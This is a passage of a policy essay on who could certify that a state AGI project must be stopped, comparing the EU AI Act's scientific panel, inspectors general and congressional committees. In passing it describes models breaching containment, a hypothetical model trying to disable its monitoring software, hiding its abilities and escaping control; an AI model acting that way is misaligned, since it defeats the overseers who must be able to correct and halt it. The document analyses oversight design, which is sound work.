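The commission's authority over reactor owners does not make it independent of the White House, either. The list of letters in NRC's *Commission Correspondence* (2026) shows that the commission sent its regulatory priorities for the year to the president's budget office in January 2026, but not whether the office asked for changes.

### The EU's scientific panel

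The European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI across the union, provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. The European Commission appointed all 60 in June 2026 and says most of them work in universities. They may not work for a company that provides AI models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

The panel's main power is to issue a "qualified alert". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), it can do so when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or when a model meets the law's conditions for "systemic risk". The law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

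*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. Members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, but more than half of the whole panel, at least 31 people, must vote for it. The alert then goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The office has two weeks to decide whether to demand information from the company, evaluate the model or request safety measures. If it does none of these, it closes the alert. The two weeks begin only when the alert is complete, and the office can delay the start by asking for more information.

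The panel also depends on the office for evidence. A third of the members must support a request for a company's documents, and the office can refuse it as unnecessary or disproportionate. If the office agrees, only the member leading the task and the colleagues assigned to help, normally two, may see the documents. Most members voting on an alert might therefore have to trust three colleagues' reading of the evidence. The regulation requires the office to give reasons when it refuses a request, but not when it closes an alert.

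The panel has been at work for only a few months. In October 2026 it held a special meeting about incidents in which companies lost control of their models, then contributed questions to the office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment and what they had changed as a result. Neither that account nor *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) mentions a qualified alert. The lack of a reported alert is only weak evidence about the panel's willingness to use its power, because the incidents had already made headlines and the office would have learned little from an alert.

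The office may also struggle to follow up an alert. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its new powers to demand access to models were about to begin.

The panel could do little about most state AI projects. Article 2 of the AI Act excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defense or national security purposes, whoever builds or runs them. The word "exclusively" leaves room to argue about whether the exclusion covers a project that also has civilian uses. A secret program to build a military model would fall outside the act, so the panel could not send an alert about it.

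### Measuring a risk and accepting it

Scientists may be the best judges of whether a model has a 1% chance of escaping human control. But whether a country should accept that chance to stay ahead of a rival depends on what people value. Even if an expert board had full powers and every document it wanted, its technical expertise would give it no better claim than anyone else to make that decision.

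A 1983 report by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, distinguished risk assessment from risk management for federal agencies that dealt mainly with hazardous chemicals. Risk assessment is estimating how large a danger is, as accurately as possible. Risk management is deciding what to do about it by weighing the harm against the cost of preventing it. For a pesticide, assessors might estimate how many extra cancers it would cause among farm workers, and managers would decide whether the larger harvest justified them. An agency that mixes the two may skew its estimate to suit the decision it prefers, and people who dislike the decision will suspect it of doing so even if it didn't.

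The council wanted agencies to keep the two ideas apart but did not recommend assigning them to separate staff, because it feared the two groups would stop talking. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes of AGI justify a separate assessment team, with weekly meetings to share information.

Her board is harder to defend on these terms. She classes decisions about whether to train or deploy a model as risk management, yet her board would make them. It would also set the level of risk the project may accept. In the invented example, the same few people would choose the 1% limit and then decide whether the model exceeded it. She admits that no clear line separates technical safety from strategy, and that fear of a rival could unconsciously affect how much risk members tolerate.

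The Manhattan Project scientists understood the physics of the atomic bomb but still disagreed about whether to use it on Japan. In June 1945 the four physicists told the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to using it, while disclaiming any special competence in political, social and military problems. Many other scientists on the project opposed using it. Giving the four physicists binding votes would not have helped the opponents, because the four favored using the bomb.

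A legislature can answer much of the objection by setting the limit itself, as the founding law does in the invented example. Elected politicians could then change the limit only by amending the law. An advisory board gives less protection, because the official who receives its advice can quietly accept a 3% risk and present the decision as a disagreement about the evidence.

The board would still have to make some value judgments. Suppose it concludes that the chance is between 0.5% and 2%. Whether it should find that the project has met the trigger depends on how much worse a miss would be than a false alarm. The 1983 report described a similar problem with chemicals. When a substance causes tumors in rats at high doses, assessors have to make an assumption about how low doses affect people, and the data may support more than one. The council recommended that agencies write guidelines for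 such choices before they considered a particular chemical.

An AI law could require the same. The board would publish its rules before the first case, including how it combines conflicting estimates and whether it assumes that a model has a dangerous ability when tests cannot rule it out. The legislature could reject rules it thought too strict or too lax. Under this arrangement, the case for a binding finding looks stronger than the case for advice alone. That case would fail if the legislature wrote "unacceptable risk" into the law instead of a number, because the scientists would then have to decide how much risk the country should accept.

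## Giving the decision to an inspector general

An inspector general works inside the department that runs a program and has a legal right to its records, whereas the scientists who oversee America's nuclear weapons plants have to ask another agency for their evidence. Inspectors general already exist across the US government, so legislators could have them certify that a project must be stopped without creating a new institution.

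### What an inspector general can do

Congress set up inspector general offices through the Inspector General Act of 1978, after the Watergate scandal. Inspectors general audit their agencies' programs and investigate misconduct. Hastings-Woodhouse lists the powers that matter most for an AI project, which are reading agency records, subpoenaing information and taking complaints from staff. Inspectors general report to the agency head and send regular reports to Congress. Under the act, the agency head supervises them but ordinarily may not stop an audit, investigation or subpoena (text published by HUD OIG, the housing department's inspector general).

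Under the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*, employees can report "a substantial and specific danger to the public health and safety" to an inspector general. The inspector general must keep the employee's name secret unless the employee consents or disclosure is unavoidable. Managers may not punish the employee for complaining unless the complaint was knowingly or recklessly false.

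In the invented example, an engineer who thought the managers had ignored bad test results could complain this way, but it is unclear whether a 3% chance of escape would count as "substantial and specific". Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that the phrase suits AI, because experts disagree widely about how likely the dangers are and when they might appear. She mentions a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

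An inspector general cannot stop a program. The office reports its findings and recommends changes, and the agency head decides what to do. An inspector general also may not take over the agency's own work, according to *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019), an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch. The opinion cites a 2001 ruling that the Transportation Department's inspector general exceeded his authority by joining a routine agency investigation.

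An AI project's inspector general could check whether engineers had run the required tests. It is less clear whether the office could estimate the chance of escape itself, since estimating that risk is part of the project's work. A founding law would have to grant that power explicitly.

### When a secretary can bar the inquiry

The rule against blocking investigations has exceptions in the departments most likely to run a state AI project. The secretary of defense may bar the Pentagon's inspector general from starting or finishing an inquiry, seeing information or issuing a subpoena. The U.S. Code limits this power to certain subjects, including operational plans, intelligence, and anything whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The secretary must also determine that the ban is necessary to protect national security interests, a case that would not be hard to make if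 the AI project were secret.

If the secretary bars an inquiry, the inspector general has 30 days to tell Congress, and the secretary has another 30 days to send Congress the reasons. The attorney general and the secretary of homeland security have similar powers to bar inquiries.

The energy secretary's power is narrower, covering certain restricted nuclear information and intelligence, according to a summary of the U.S. Code, and the secretary must explain a refusal to the inspector general in writing within seven days. The Energy Department runs the Genesis Mission, and many of that program's records presumably concern neither nuclear secrets nor intelligence. The department's inspector general might therefore see more of the program than the Pentagon's could see of a military project.

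A notice to Congress is a useful warning, but it doesn't get the inspector general any documents. In the invented example, the certifier has 60 days to make a finding. If the responsible minister barred the inquiry on the first day under rules like the Pentagon's, legislators might not receive the reasons until day 60. If the law let the project continue by default, training could begin the next morning, whereas a law that ended the project by default would give the minister a strong reason not to bar the inquiry.

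### The 2019 complaint

The closest thing in American law to certification by an inspector general is the "urgent concern" process for intelligence staff. Employees or contractors who want to tell Congress about a serious problem can first take it to the inspector general of the intelligence community, who oversees 18 intelligence organizations. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the director of national intelligence, who has seven days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees. The director may add comments, but a finding that the complaint appears credible is supposed to have a fixed consequence, as a certifier's finding would.

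On August 12, 2019, an intelligence employee complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, to help his 2020 re-election campaign. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, saw some signs that the complainant might favor a rival candidate but still found the complaint credible and urgent. He sent it to the acting director of national intelligence on August 26.

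The acting director's general counsel asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether the director had to forward the complaint. On September 3 the office answered that he did not, and the acting director withheld it. An urgent concern must relate to "the funding, administration, or operation of an intelligence activity" under the director's authority. Atkinson had reasoned that the complaint qualified because the intelligence agencies, under the director, protect elections from foreign interference. The office disagreed because the president is not part of the intelligence community and his diplomatic call was not an intelligence activity.

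The lawyers took the case away from Atkinson by deciding that the law did not cover the complaint, though they did not dispute his view that it was credible. The same could happen to an AI certifier. Government lawyers might accept that a model had tried to escape, but argue that it did so in a contractor's data center and that the trigger covers only the government's own machines. A founding law could prevent this by letting the certifier's reading of the trigger stand until a court overturns it.

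On September 9, Atkinson wrote to the House intelligence committee to say that the complaint existed. The committees received it later that month, after the dispute had become public, and in December the House impeached Trump. The Senate acquitted him in February 2020. The step the statute relied on had failed, so the information reached Congress largely because of Atkinson's letter.

Trump fired Atkinson in April 2020, saying he had lost confidence in him. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Trump gave that reason for dismissing two inspectors general in 2020. Presidents already had to give Congress 30 days' notice of a removal. In 2022, Congress responded to the firings by also requiring detailed reasons specific to each case.

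Atkinson's finding is still disputed. In April 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), then under Tulsi Gabbard, accused him of helping to manufacture a conspiracy. ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026) points out that he interviewed only four people and never asked for the transcript of the call. Gabbard served the president whom the complaint had accused, so her office was hardly neutral, but its specific criticisms deserve an answer.

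The statute required Atkinson to decide only whether the complaint appeared credible, and gave him two weeks. He testified that he had not tried to establish whether the events happened. That standard is reasonable for sending a complaint to Congress, and might be enough for ordering a halt, but it is far too low for ending a national program.

### Two weeks to find the evidence

Christopher Fox became the intelligence community's inspector general in October 2025. In *Statement for the Record*, Fox (2026) told the House intelligence committee that his office had received 52 urgent-concern complaints in five fiscal years. He said the office could not look "directly under the hood" because the agencies control their own systems, staff and records. In one ordinary misconduct case, his office waited 16 months to coordinate with the FBI before it could interview a contractor who had searched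 159 people's security files without permission.

Fox also described an urgent-concern complaint that arrived in January 2026, about how an intelligence agency had investigated some of ODNI's staff. He asked several parts of the agency for records, including its inspector general. That office said it knew of no "responsive documents", although it had opened a review of the same matter eight days earlier. On day 14, when he had to decide, Fox was not confident that his team had the evidence it needed. He had a reason to stress the obstacles, because he was asking Congress for criminal investigators and stronger powers. Even so, an inspector general with a clear statutory right to the records had trouble getting them from another inspector general.

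The Intelligence Community Inspector General (2026) reported seven urgent-concern complaints between October 2025 and March 2026 and found none both urgent and credible. It rejected three and could not rule on two because the complainants lacked legal standing. Another was still open, and the seventh complainant withdrew. For one of the rejected complaints, further evidence arrived after the 14-day period ended. These figures can't show whether the complaints were weak or the investigators saw too little.

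One of the complainants without standing worked for an organization that did not count as part of the intelligence community. An AI law would need to avoid this gap, because the first person to notice a danger might work for the company that owns the data center.

A 2025 complaint alleged that, for political reasons, Gabbard had restricted a highly classified report and an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime. The acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, found the allegation against Gabbard not credible and could not assess the other, according to CBS News. She still treated the complaint as urgent. Her successor, Fox, said he would have called it non-urgent but respected her decision and sent it to congressional leaders, according to PBS's *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took*.

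Two inspectors general read the same complaint under the same statute and disagreed about its urgency. Fox may have been right, but he had been a senior adviser to Gabbard before taking the job, so her critics had little reason to trust his judgment.

The complaint reached Congress in February 2026, about nine months after the complainant filed it in May 2025, according to a letter from Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026). The complainant's lawyers at Whistleblower Aid (2026) date the first filing to mid-April. Gabbard, whom the complaint accused, had to issue security guidance before the complainant could approach Congress, and she had not done so, which was one reason for the delay. She said her acting general counsel had never told her the guidance was outstanding. When the congressional leaders asked for the underlying intelligence report, which they needed to judge the complaint, her office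 refused, citing executive privilege.

### The removals of January 2025

On January 24, 2025, four days after returning to office, Trump fired 17 inspectors general with identical two-sentence emails citing "changing priorities". They included the inspectors general of all but two cabinet departments, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. Trump had given Congress neither the 30 days' notice the law requires nor detailed reasons for each removal. The White House called the inspectors general "rogue, partisan bureaucrats", and its lawyers argued that the limits on removal were unconstitutional.

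Eight of the fired inspectors general sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes wrote that it was "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them. According to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can't be reinstated despite Trump's 'obvious' law breaking, court decides* (2025), she reasoned that Trump could give notice and remove them again 30 days later, so losing those 30 days was not the irreparable harm needed to justify a court order. She postponed the question of back pay until the Supreme Court ruled in a case about the president's power to remove other officials.

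The Supreme Court ruled for the president in that case in June 2026. In July, Reyes told both sides to prepare requests for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Storch v. Hegseth*. Back pay, if the plaintiffs eventually win it, will not restore the investigations they would have led.

*Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that by June 2026, Trump had fired nearly 20 inspectors general and his administration had put a hold on funding for the council that coordinates their work. By September 2025, he had also replaced the acting heads of three inspector general offices. One of those replaced, at the Education Department, had told Congress that officials were obstructing her investigation of staff cuts. *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* (Katz and Alms, 2026) describes canceled reports and deleted web pages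 as further signs of weaker oversight.

The notice period is a particular weakness when the certifier has a deadline. In the invented example, a president who announced the removal on the first day of the 60-day inquiry could lawfully replace the inspector general halfway through. The president could choose an acting successor from the staff of any inspector general's office, and the successor would have a month to learn the case and decide it.

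### A special inspector general for AI

Congress sometimes creates a special inspector general for a single large program, as it did for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and for the Troubled Asset Relief Program, the bank rescue that began in 2008. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests one for a government AGI project, mainly to audit how well the project manages its risks.

A special office would follow one project full time, while the Pentagon's inspector general oversees a whole department. Its staff could learn how the tests work, keep records as managers came and went, and notice when a safety limit changed between models. Congress could also give it authority over every agency and contractor in the project, without letting anyone bar its inquiries.

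Giving the decision to an inspector general could also help staff. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a Nuclear Regulatory Commission procedure in which a three-person panel reviews an employee's technical objection. She suggests that auditors could fill that role in an AI project, and that a representative could speak for objectors who wanted to stay anonymous. The safety team could then challenge the managers' estimate without relying on those managers to hear the objection.

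Expertise would be harder to supply. The law calls for inspectors general with skills in fields such as accounting, auditing, law and investigations, and few people know both auditing and AI. The intelligence community's inspector general made 30 new recommendations in the six months to March 2026, and 21 came from an audit of ODNI's financial statements. Such audits are poor preparation for judging whether a model is hiding its abilities. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes recruiting from groups such as METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, but a scientific board would want to hire many of the same people.

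An inspector general also lacks the power to halt a project. The Afghanistan office reported for years on waste and failing projects, but it could not stop the spending, which continued until the Afghan government fell in 2021. A special inspector general for AI with only the usual powers could likewise document a danger while training continued. Congress could add a power to halt training, or require the project to end after a positive finding, but a single official would then make the decision that Hastings-Woodhouse gives to a supermajority of a board.

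Suppose the invented project has a special inspector general as its certifier. A safety engineer complains in confidence, and investigators collect the test logs. The logs show that the managers' 0.2% estimate of the chance of escape left out two tests in which the model tried to disable its monitoring software. The managers reply that they have since fixed the fault. The inspector general can establish that the tests took place, who left them out and whether anyone put pressure on the safety team, but these findings don't settle whether the chance of escape is now above 1%.

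It would make more sense for the inspector general to certify facts about the project's conduct and for a scientific board to certify the risk. The law could require a halt whenever the inspector general found that the project had skipped a required test, concealed a result or punished someone for reporting one. The board would then decide whether to terminate the project, using evidence that the inspector general had checked for gaps. This arrangement would still depend on the inspector general getting the project's logs and staying in office long enough to review them.

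Legislators could watch for several signs that the arrangement was failing:

- The post stays vacant, or goes to someone who recently worked for the head of the project.
- The deadline arrives while requests for test logs are still unanswered.
- Government lawyers decide which dangers the trigger covers.
- A minister bars an inquiry, and the legislature receives the notice but does nothing.
- The office publishes many reports on contracts and timesheets but few on the model's tests.
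- Staff stop complaining, although the safety team and the managers still disagree.

The last sign is the hardest to interpret, because a project with few problems would also produce few complaints. An inspector general could check by privately asking current and former engineers whether they had ever held back a concern.

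## Giving the decision to a legislature or its committees

Legislators, or a committee of them, seem a natural choice to certify that a project must end. A president can fire an inspector general but not a member of Congress. Legislators also control the project's money, write the conditions for stopping it, and answer to the voters who would bear the risk. In the United States, though, a vote by one chamber or one committee cannot bind the executive branch.

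### The limit set in 1983

The limit comes from a deportation case. Jagdish Chadha, a Kenyan-born student with a British passport, stayed in the United States after his visa expired. In 1974 an immigration judge let him remain because deportation would cause him extreme hardship. Immigration law allowed either chamber of Congress to cancel such a decision, and in 1975 the House of Representatives did so.

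In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto. It reasoned that a vote changing the legal rights or duties of people outside Congress is legislation, whatever the statute calls it. Congress can legislate only by passing a measure in both chambers and presenting it to the president, who may veto it. Justice Byron White, dissenting, counted nearly 200 other provisions that the ruling would undo.

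A law would almost certainly fail for the same reason if it ended the AI project whenever a congressional committee found that the chance of escape exceeded 1%, or if it let the Senate decide alone.

Congress probably can't let its own auditors make a binding decision either. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court considered a law that let the head of GAO determine automatic budget cuts, which the president then had to carry out. Congress can remove the head of GAO, and the Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power. GAO could still report that a project had met its trigger, but the report could not end the project.

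### What Congress can still do

Congress can write the consequence into the original statute and leave the finding to someone else, as it did with the Nunn-McCurdy Act's presumption of termination. Congress then doesn't have to vote again when the finding is made, but the certifier has to be someone outside Congress.

Congress can also vote on each case by joint resolution, which has the force of law because it passes both chambers and goes to the president. It matters a great deal whether a resolution is needed to stop the project or to continue it. If the project continues unless Congress passes a resolution of disapproval, a president who wants the project will veto the resolution. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so if every member votes, 34 senators or 146 representatives can keep the project going.

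For example, the National Emergencies Act originally let the two chambers of Congress end an emergency without the president. After *Chadha*, Congress switched to a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared to build a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the emergency continued because the House vote to override him, 248 to 181, was short of two-thirds.

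Under a resolution of approval, the project stops unless Congress votes to let it continue. A majority of either chamber can end the project by refusing to approve it, which gives Congress nearly the power it lost in *Chadha*. This is constitutional because the original statute ends the project, and the refusal only leaves that statute in effect.

Congress used this method with the MX nuclear missile. It provided $1.5 billion for 21 missiles but barred the Pentagon from spending the money until both chambers had voted again. The votes came in March 1985, just after arms talks with the Soviet Union had opened in Geneva, and the Reagan administration argued that a refusal would weaken its negotiators. The Senate released the money by 55 votes to 45 and the House by 219 to 213. The managers of an AI project could similarly argue that stopping it would weaken the country against a rival state,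 regardless of the test results.

A committee can block either kind of resolution, and so can a Senate filibuster, which takes 60 votes to end. Congress can prevent this with a fast timetable that forces the resolution out of committee, limits debate and guarantees a final vote by simple majority. But each chamber controls its own rules and can set the timetable aside. In March 2025 the House voted not to count the remaining days of that year's session as calendar days for resolutions to end an emergency that Trump had used to justify some of his tariffs. This paused the timetable, so the Republican majority avoided a forced vote.

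Control over funding may be Congress's strongest tool. The Constitution forbids spending without an appropriation, and Congress funds most programs a year at a time. It can release part of a project's budget and withhold the rest until a named official certifies that the required tests are complete.

The power over money also gives committees influence they don't legally have. Since *Chadha*, Congress has kept writing clauses that require a committee's approval, and presidents have called them unenforceable. When Reagan said so about a NASA clause in 1984, a House committee threatened to take away the spending flexibility that came with it. NASA's administrator offered to keep seeking approval by informal agreement.

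Withholding money works less well if a contractor pays for the computers. It also works less well if the model already exists, because storing a copy of the weights costs almost nothing, even though training may cost billions of dollars.

Britain's Parliament could legally let one chamber, or even a committee, end a project. Many British laws already allow one chamber to annul a minister's regulations. But a British government normally holds office because it controls a majority in the House of Commons, so most of the members voting on whether the project is dangerous would belong to the party whose ministers run it. The Commons has very rarely annulled a regulation.

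### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress once had a committee closely and continuously supervise a secret technology program. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put America's nuclear work under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee it. The committee had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five members of the same party from each chamber.

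The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy "fully and currently informed", and in 1954 Congress extended this duty to the Defense Department's nuclear work. Most committees have to ask for information, so they tend to learn only about problems they already suspect. Here, the law required officials to report even what the committee had not thought to ask about.

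The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was the only joint committee of the US Congress that could send bills to the floor of both chambers, and it handled nearly all nuclear legislation. It gradually gained control over the Atomic Energy Commission's budget requests. Some of the commission's decisions could take effect only after they had been before the committee for a set number of days.

The committee used much of this power to demand a bigger program. Its chairman in 1949, Brien McMahon, pressed President Truman to develop the hydrogen bomb. Later members championed nuclear submarines and wanted the government to build power reactors faster than the Eisenhower administration wanted to. In 1957 the committee produced the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. By the early 1970s, when scientists were questioning whether reactors' emergency cooling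 would work, critics regarded the committee as the program's advocate.

Some members also had jobs at home to protect. Clinton Anderson's state, New Mexico, had the bomb design laboratory at Los Alamos. Henry Jackson's Washington State had the Hanford plutonium works, and Albert Gore Sr.'s Tennessee had the uranium plants at Oak Ridge. Legislators like these had the most reason to seek a seat on the committee and master a difficult subject.

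The charge of advocacy is fair, but the committee also made the arsenal safer. In 1960 its members toured NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear weapons under weak control. In some places a lone American sentry guarded armed aircraft that allied pilots were ready to fly. The committee's report helped persuade President Kennedy to put electronic locks on the weapons. Ordinary members of Congress lacked the access to discover the problem. But the locks did not require anyone to give up a weapon, and the committee's record offers far less reason to think it would have certified that the program itself had to end.

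In 1974 Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission, largely because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Critics had much the same complaint about Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The House took away the committee's power over legislation in January 1977, other committees divided up its work, and Congress abolished it later that year.

### Whom recent AI bills would put in charge

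The main AI bills of 2025 and 2026 would not restore powers like the Joint Committee's. Most would have executive agencies or private auditors look for dangers, and several provide no way to stop a model that turns out to be dangerous.

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would have the energy secretary test models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Developers would have to hand over their code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused could not deploy its model and would pay at least $1 million a day, but one that cooperated could release its model whatever the test results. The secretary would report the risks to the developer and, within 360 days, send Congress a recommendation for a permanent system of oversight.

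The bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario would be a poor model for a termination trigger because it includes any case in which an AI system "behaves contrary to its instruction". A chatbot that wrote four paragraphs when its operator asked for three would meet this definition. Such a broad definition does little harm in a program that collects data, but a law that used it to decide which projects to end would end all of them.

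The bill contains a small example of a resolution of approval. The secretary could propose a new definition of the models to be tested, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. If Congress did nothing, the old computing threshold would remain, even if developers had learned to build dangerous models with less computing power.

The secretary would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a commentary from MIRI, a research institute that warns of catastrophe from superintelligence, welcomes this as a sign that the sponsors take the danger seriously. If Congress chose nationalization, it would create a state AI project, but the bill doesn't provide for anyone to certify that such a project must be stopped.

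Other senators have focused on early access to models. One bill would have created an AI Safety Board and provided for 45 days of access, but opponents blocked it in the Senate on September 29, 2026. Senator Mark Warner's bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board and give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before the model entered commerce, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). Companies that failed to comply would pay fines of at least $100,000 a day. Early access helps a certifier only if the company has to wait for its answer before releasing the model. These fines would punish a company for withholding a model, not for releasing one that the agency considered dangerous.

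Several proposals go further and would create a power to stop models. A July bill from Representative Ted Lieu would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The SAFE AI Act, which two House Democrats and a Republican outlined on November 19, would require safety frameworks and incident reports. It would also create emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", as Representative Sara Jacobs put it in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

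Requiring an "immediate" danger is sensible for an emergency halt but works badly as a trigger for termination. In the hypothetical example, training has not begun, so the managers could truthfully say that a 3% chance of escape is not an immediate danger. The model might already have copied itself elsewhere by the time the danger became immediate.

A House plan from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have private verifiers certify that a model is too dangerous and leave attorneys general and judges to decide what follows. According to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece that supports the plan, licensed verifiers would monitor the most powerful models and report to the federal AI testing center at least twice a year. If a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a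 court to block it. For a state project, the federal attorney general would not be independent, because he or she serves the president who runs it.

The wording of the standard also matters. *The Great American AI Act*, a House discussion draft from June 2026, defines acceptable risk mitigation partly in terms of a model's "anticipated benefits", so anyone applying the definition would have to judge the model's value as well as its danger. Supporters of a national AI project could exploit that requirement as easily as they could exploit Nunn-McCurdy's national security finding.

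Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune negotiated with Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models. A company could challenge the decision in federal court (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests. By late September the talks had stalled. Cruz said that any committee action would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

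None of these proposals would clearly cover a government's own project. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill applies to a "person" who develops AI for use in interstate or foreign commerce, and American courts normally presume that "person" in a federal statute excludes the federal government. The bill also defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so a secret model that never left a government laboratory would not count as deployed. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), another of Obernolte's bills, also concerns AI "in interstate and foreign commerce". In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill's Republican cosponsor Scott Franklin described its targets as a "handful of companies". Lieu's bill and the Senate draft were also written with companies in mind.

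A contractor might have to submit the version of a model that it sells to the public, while the government's version goes unreviewed. To avoid this, Congress would have to name the project in the law and state that the trigger binds federal agencies.

### The Congress that sits from January 2027

Bills that have not become law by early January 2027 will lapse with the old Congress, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress. Their senators chose Chuck Schumer over Chris Van Hollen as majority leader on December 1, according to ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026).

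Before that vote, Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to both candidates asking for independent evaluation of AI models and a possible ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI without human control. In the letter, he also proposed a select committee on AI that would work alongside the existing committees (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). In September, Ben Ray Luján had called for a bipartisan Senate committee, as Keith (2026) reported in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*.

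Others want a committee drawn from both chambers, as the atomic energy committee was. Giella's *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (2026) reports that Van Hollen proposed one in his reply to Hickenlooper. The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argues for one that would deal with the danger of automated AI research.

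A committee could investigate the government's own AI work more easily than these bills could regulate it, because a committee can look into federal programs as well as companies. If Congress gave it the old right to be "fully and currently informed", officials would have to report warning signs without being asked. *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026) reports that in September Schumer had to ask the administration to brief senators on how it was testing powerful models. Even so, a new committee could not end a project by its own vote.

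The new majority would also be too small to impose a trigger on an unwilling president. Trump could veto any law that let someone else end a project he wanted. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold as many as 56 Senate seats, and with 56 they would need four Republicans to end a filibuster and eleven to override a veto. Congress might have a better chance if it attached the trigger to a bill that funds the project, since the president would then have to accept both or neither.

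### Should legislators make the finding?

The best argument for giving the decision to Congress is that people never agreed to let scientists or inspectors risk their lives. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) reports that more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress.

This argument supports letting legislators set the limit on risk, as the invented project's founding law does, but not having them estimate the risk. It is also weaker if they decide in secret. Hickok and Rotenberg criticize Schumer, then majority leader, for holding off-the-record meetings on AI in 2023. A classified vote on a state project would be worse, because voters could not hold members responsible for a decision they never heard about.

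Congress has also lost much of its technical help. In 1995 it closed the Office of Technology Assessment, its in-house group of technology analysts. Moran (2026) calls for rebuilding it in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*. Without such staff, members would probably learn about the AI project from its managers. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) proposes a temporary bipartisan commission of people from government and the private sector, like those Congress set up after the Cold War and the September 11 attacks. A commission could help design the law, but a certifier needs permanent staff who know the project's tests.

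Speed is a bigger problem. A Congress that could not agree on a bill in the months before an election is unlikely to interpret disputed test logs within 60 days. Members leave Washington for weeks at a time, and the leaders of either chamber can delay a vote that would embarrass their party.

Party loyalty could also decide the result. Members of the president's party would face pressure to find the project safe, and the opposition might welcome an excuse to end it. Hickenlooper's letter says a select committee would help position Democrats as the party Americans trust. That is a normal political aim, but an awkward one for a committee certifying whether a project must be stopped.

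AI does not yet divide Congress along party lines, though. *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026), a commentary from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, describes two possible alliances. In one, progressive Democrats and populist Republicans want to constrain AI. In the other, members of both parties want to speed up its adoption. Votes on a private company's model might therefore cross party lines, but members would be under much more pressure to vote with their party on a president's own flagship project.

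Legislators usually have a reason to continue a project that brings jobs to their districts. A large AI project would employ people at laboratories and data centers in many districts, and its managers could spread the contracts to win votes, as weapons makers do. But data centers also raise fears about electricity bills and water supplies, so some legislators might vote to end a safe project because their constituents dislike a local data center.

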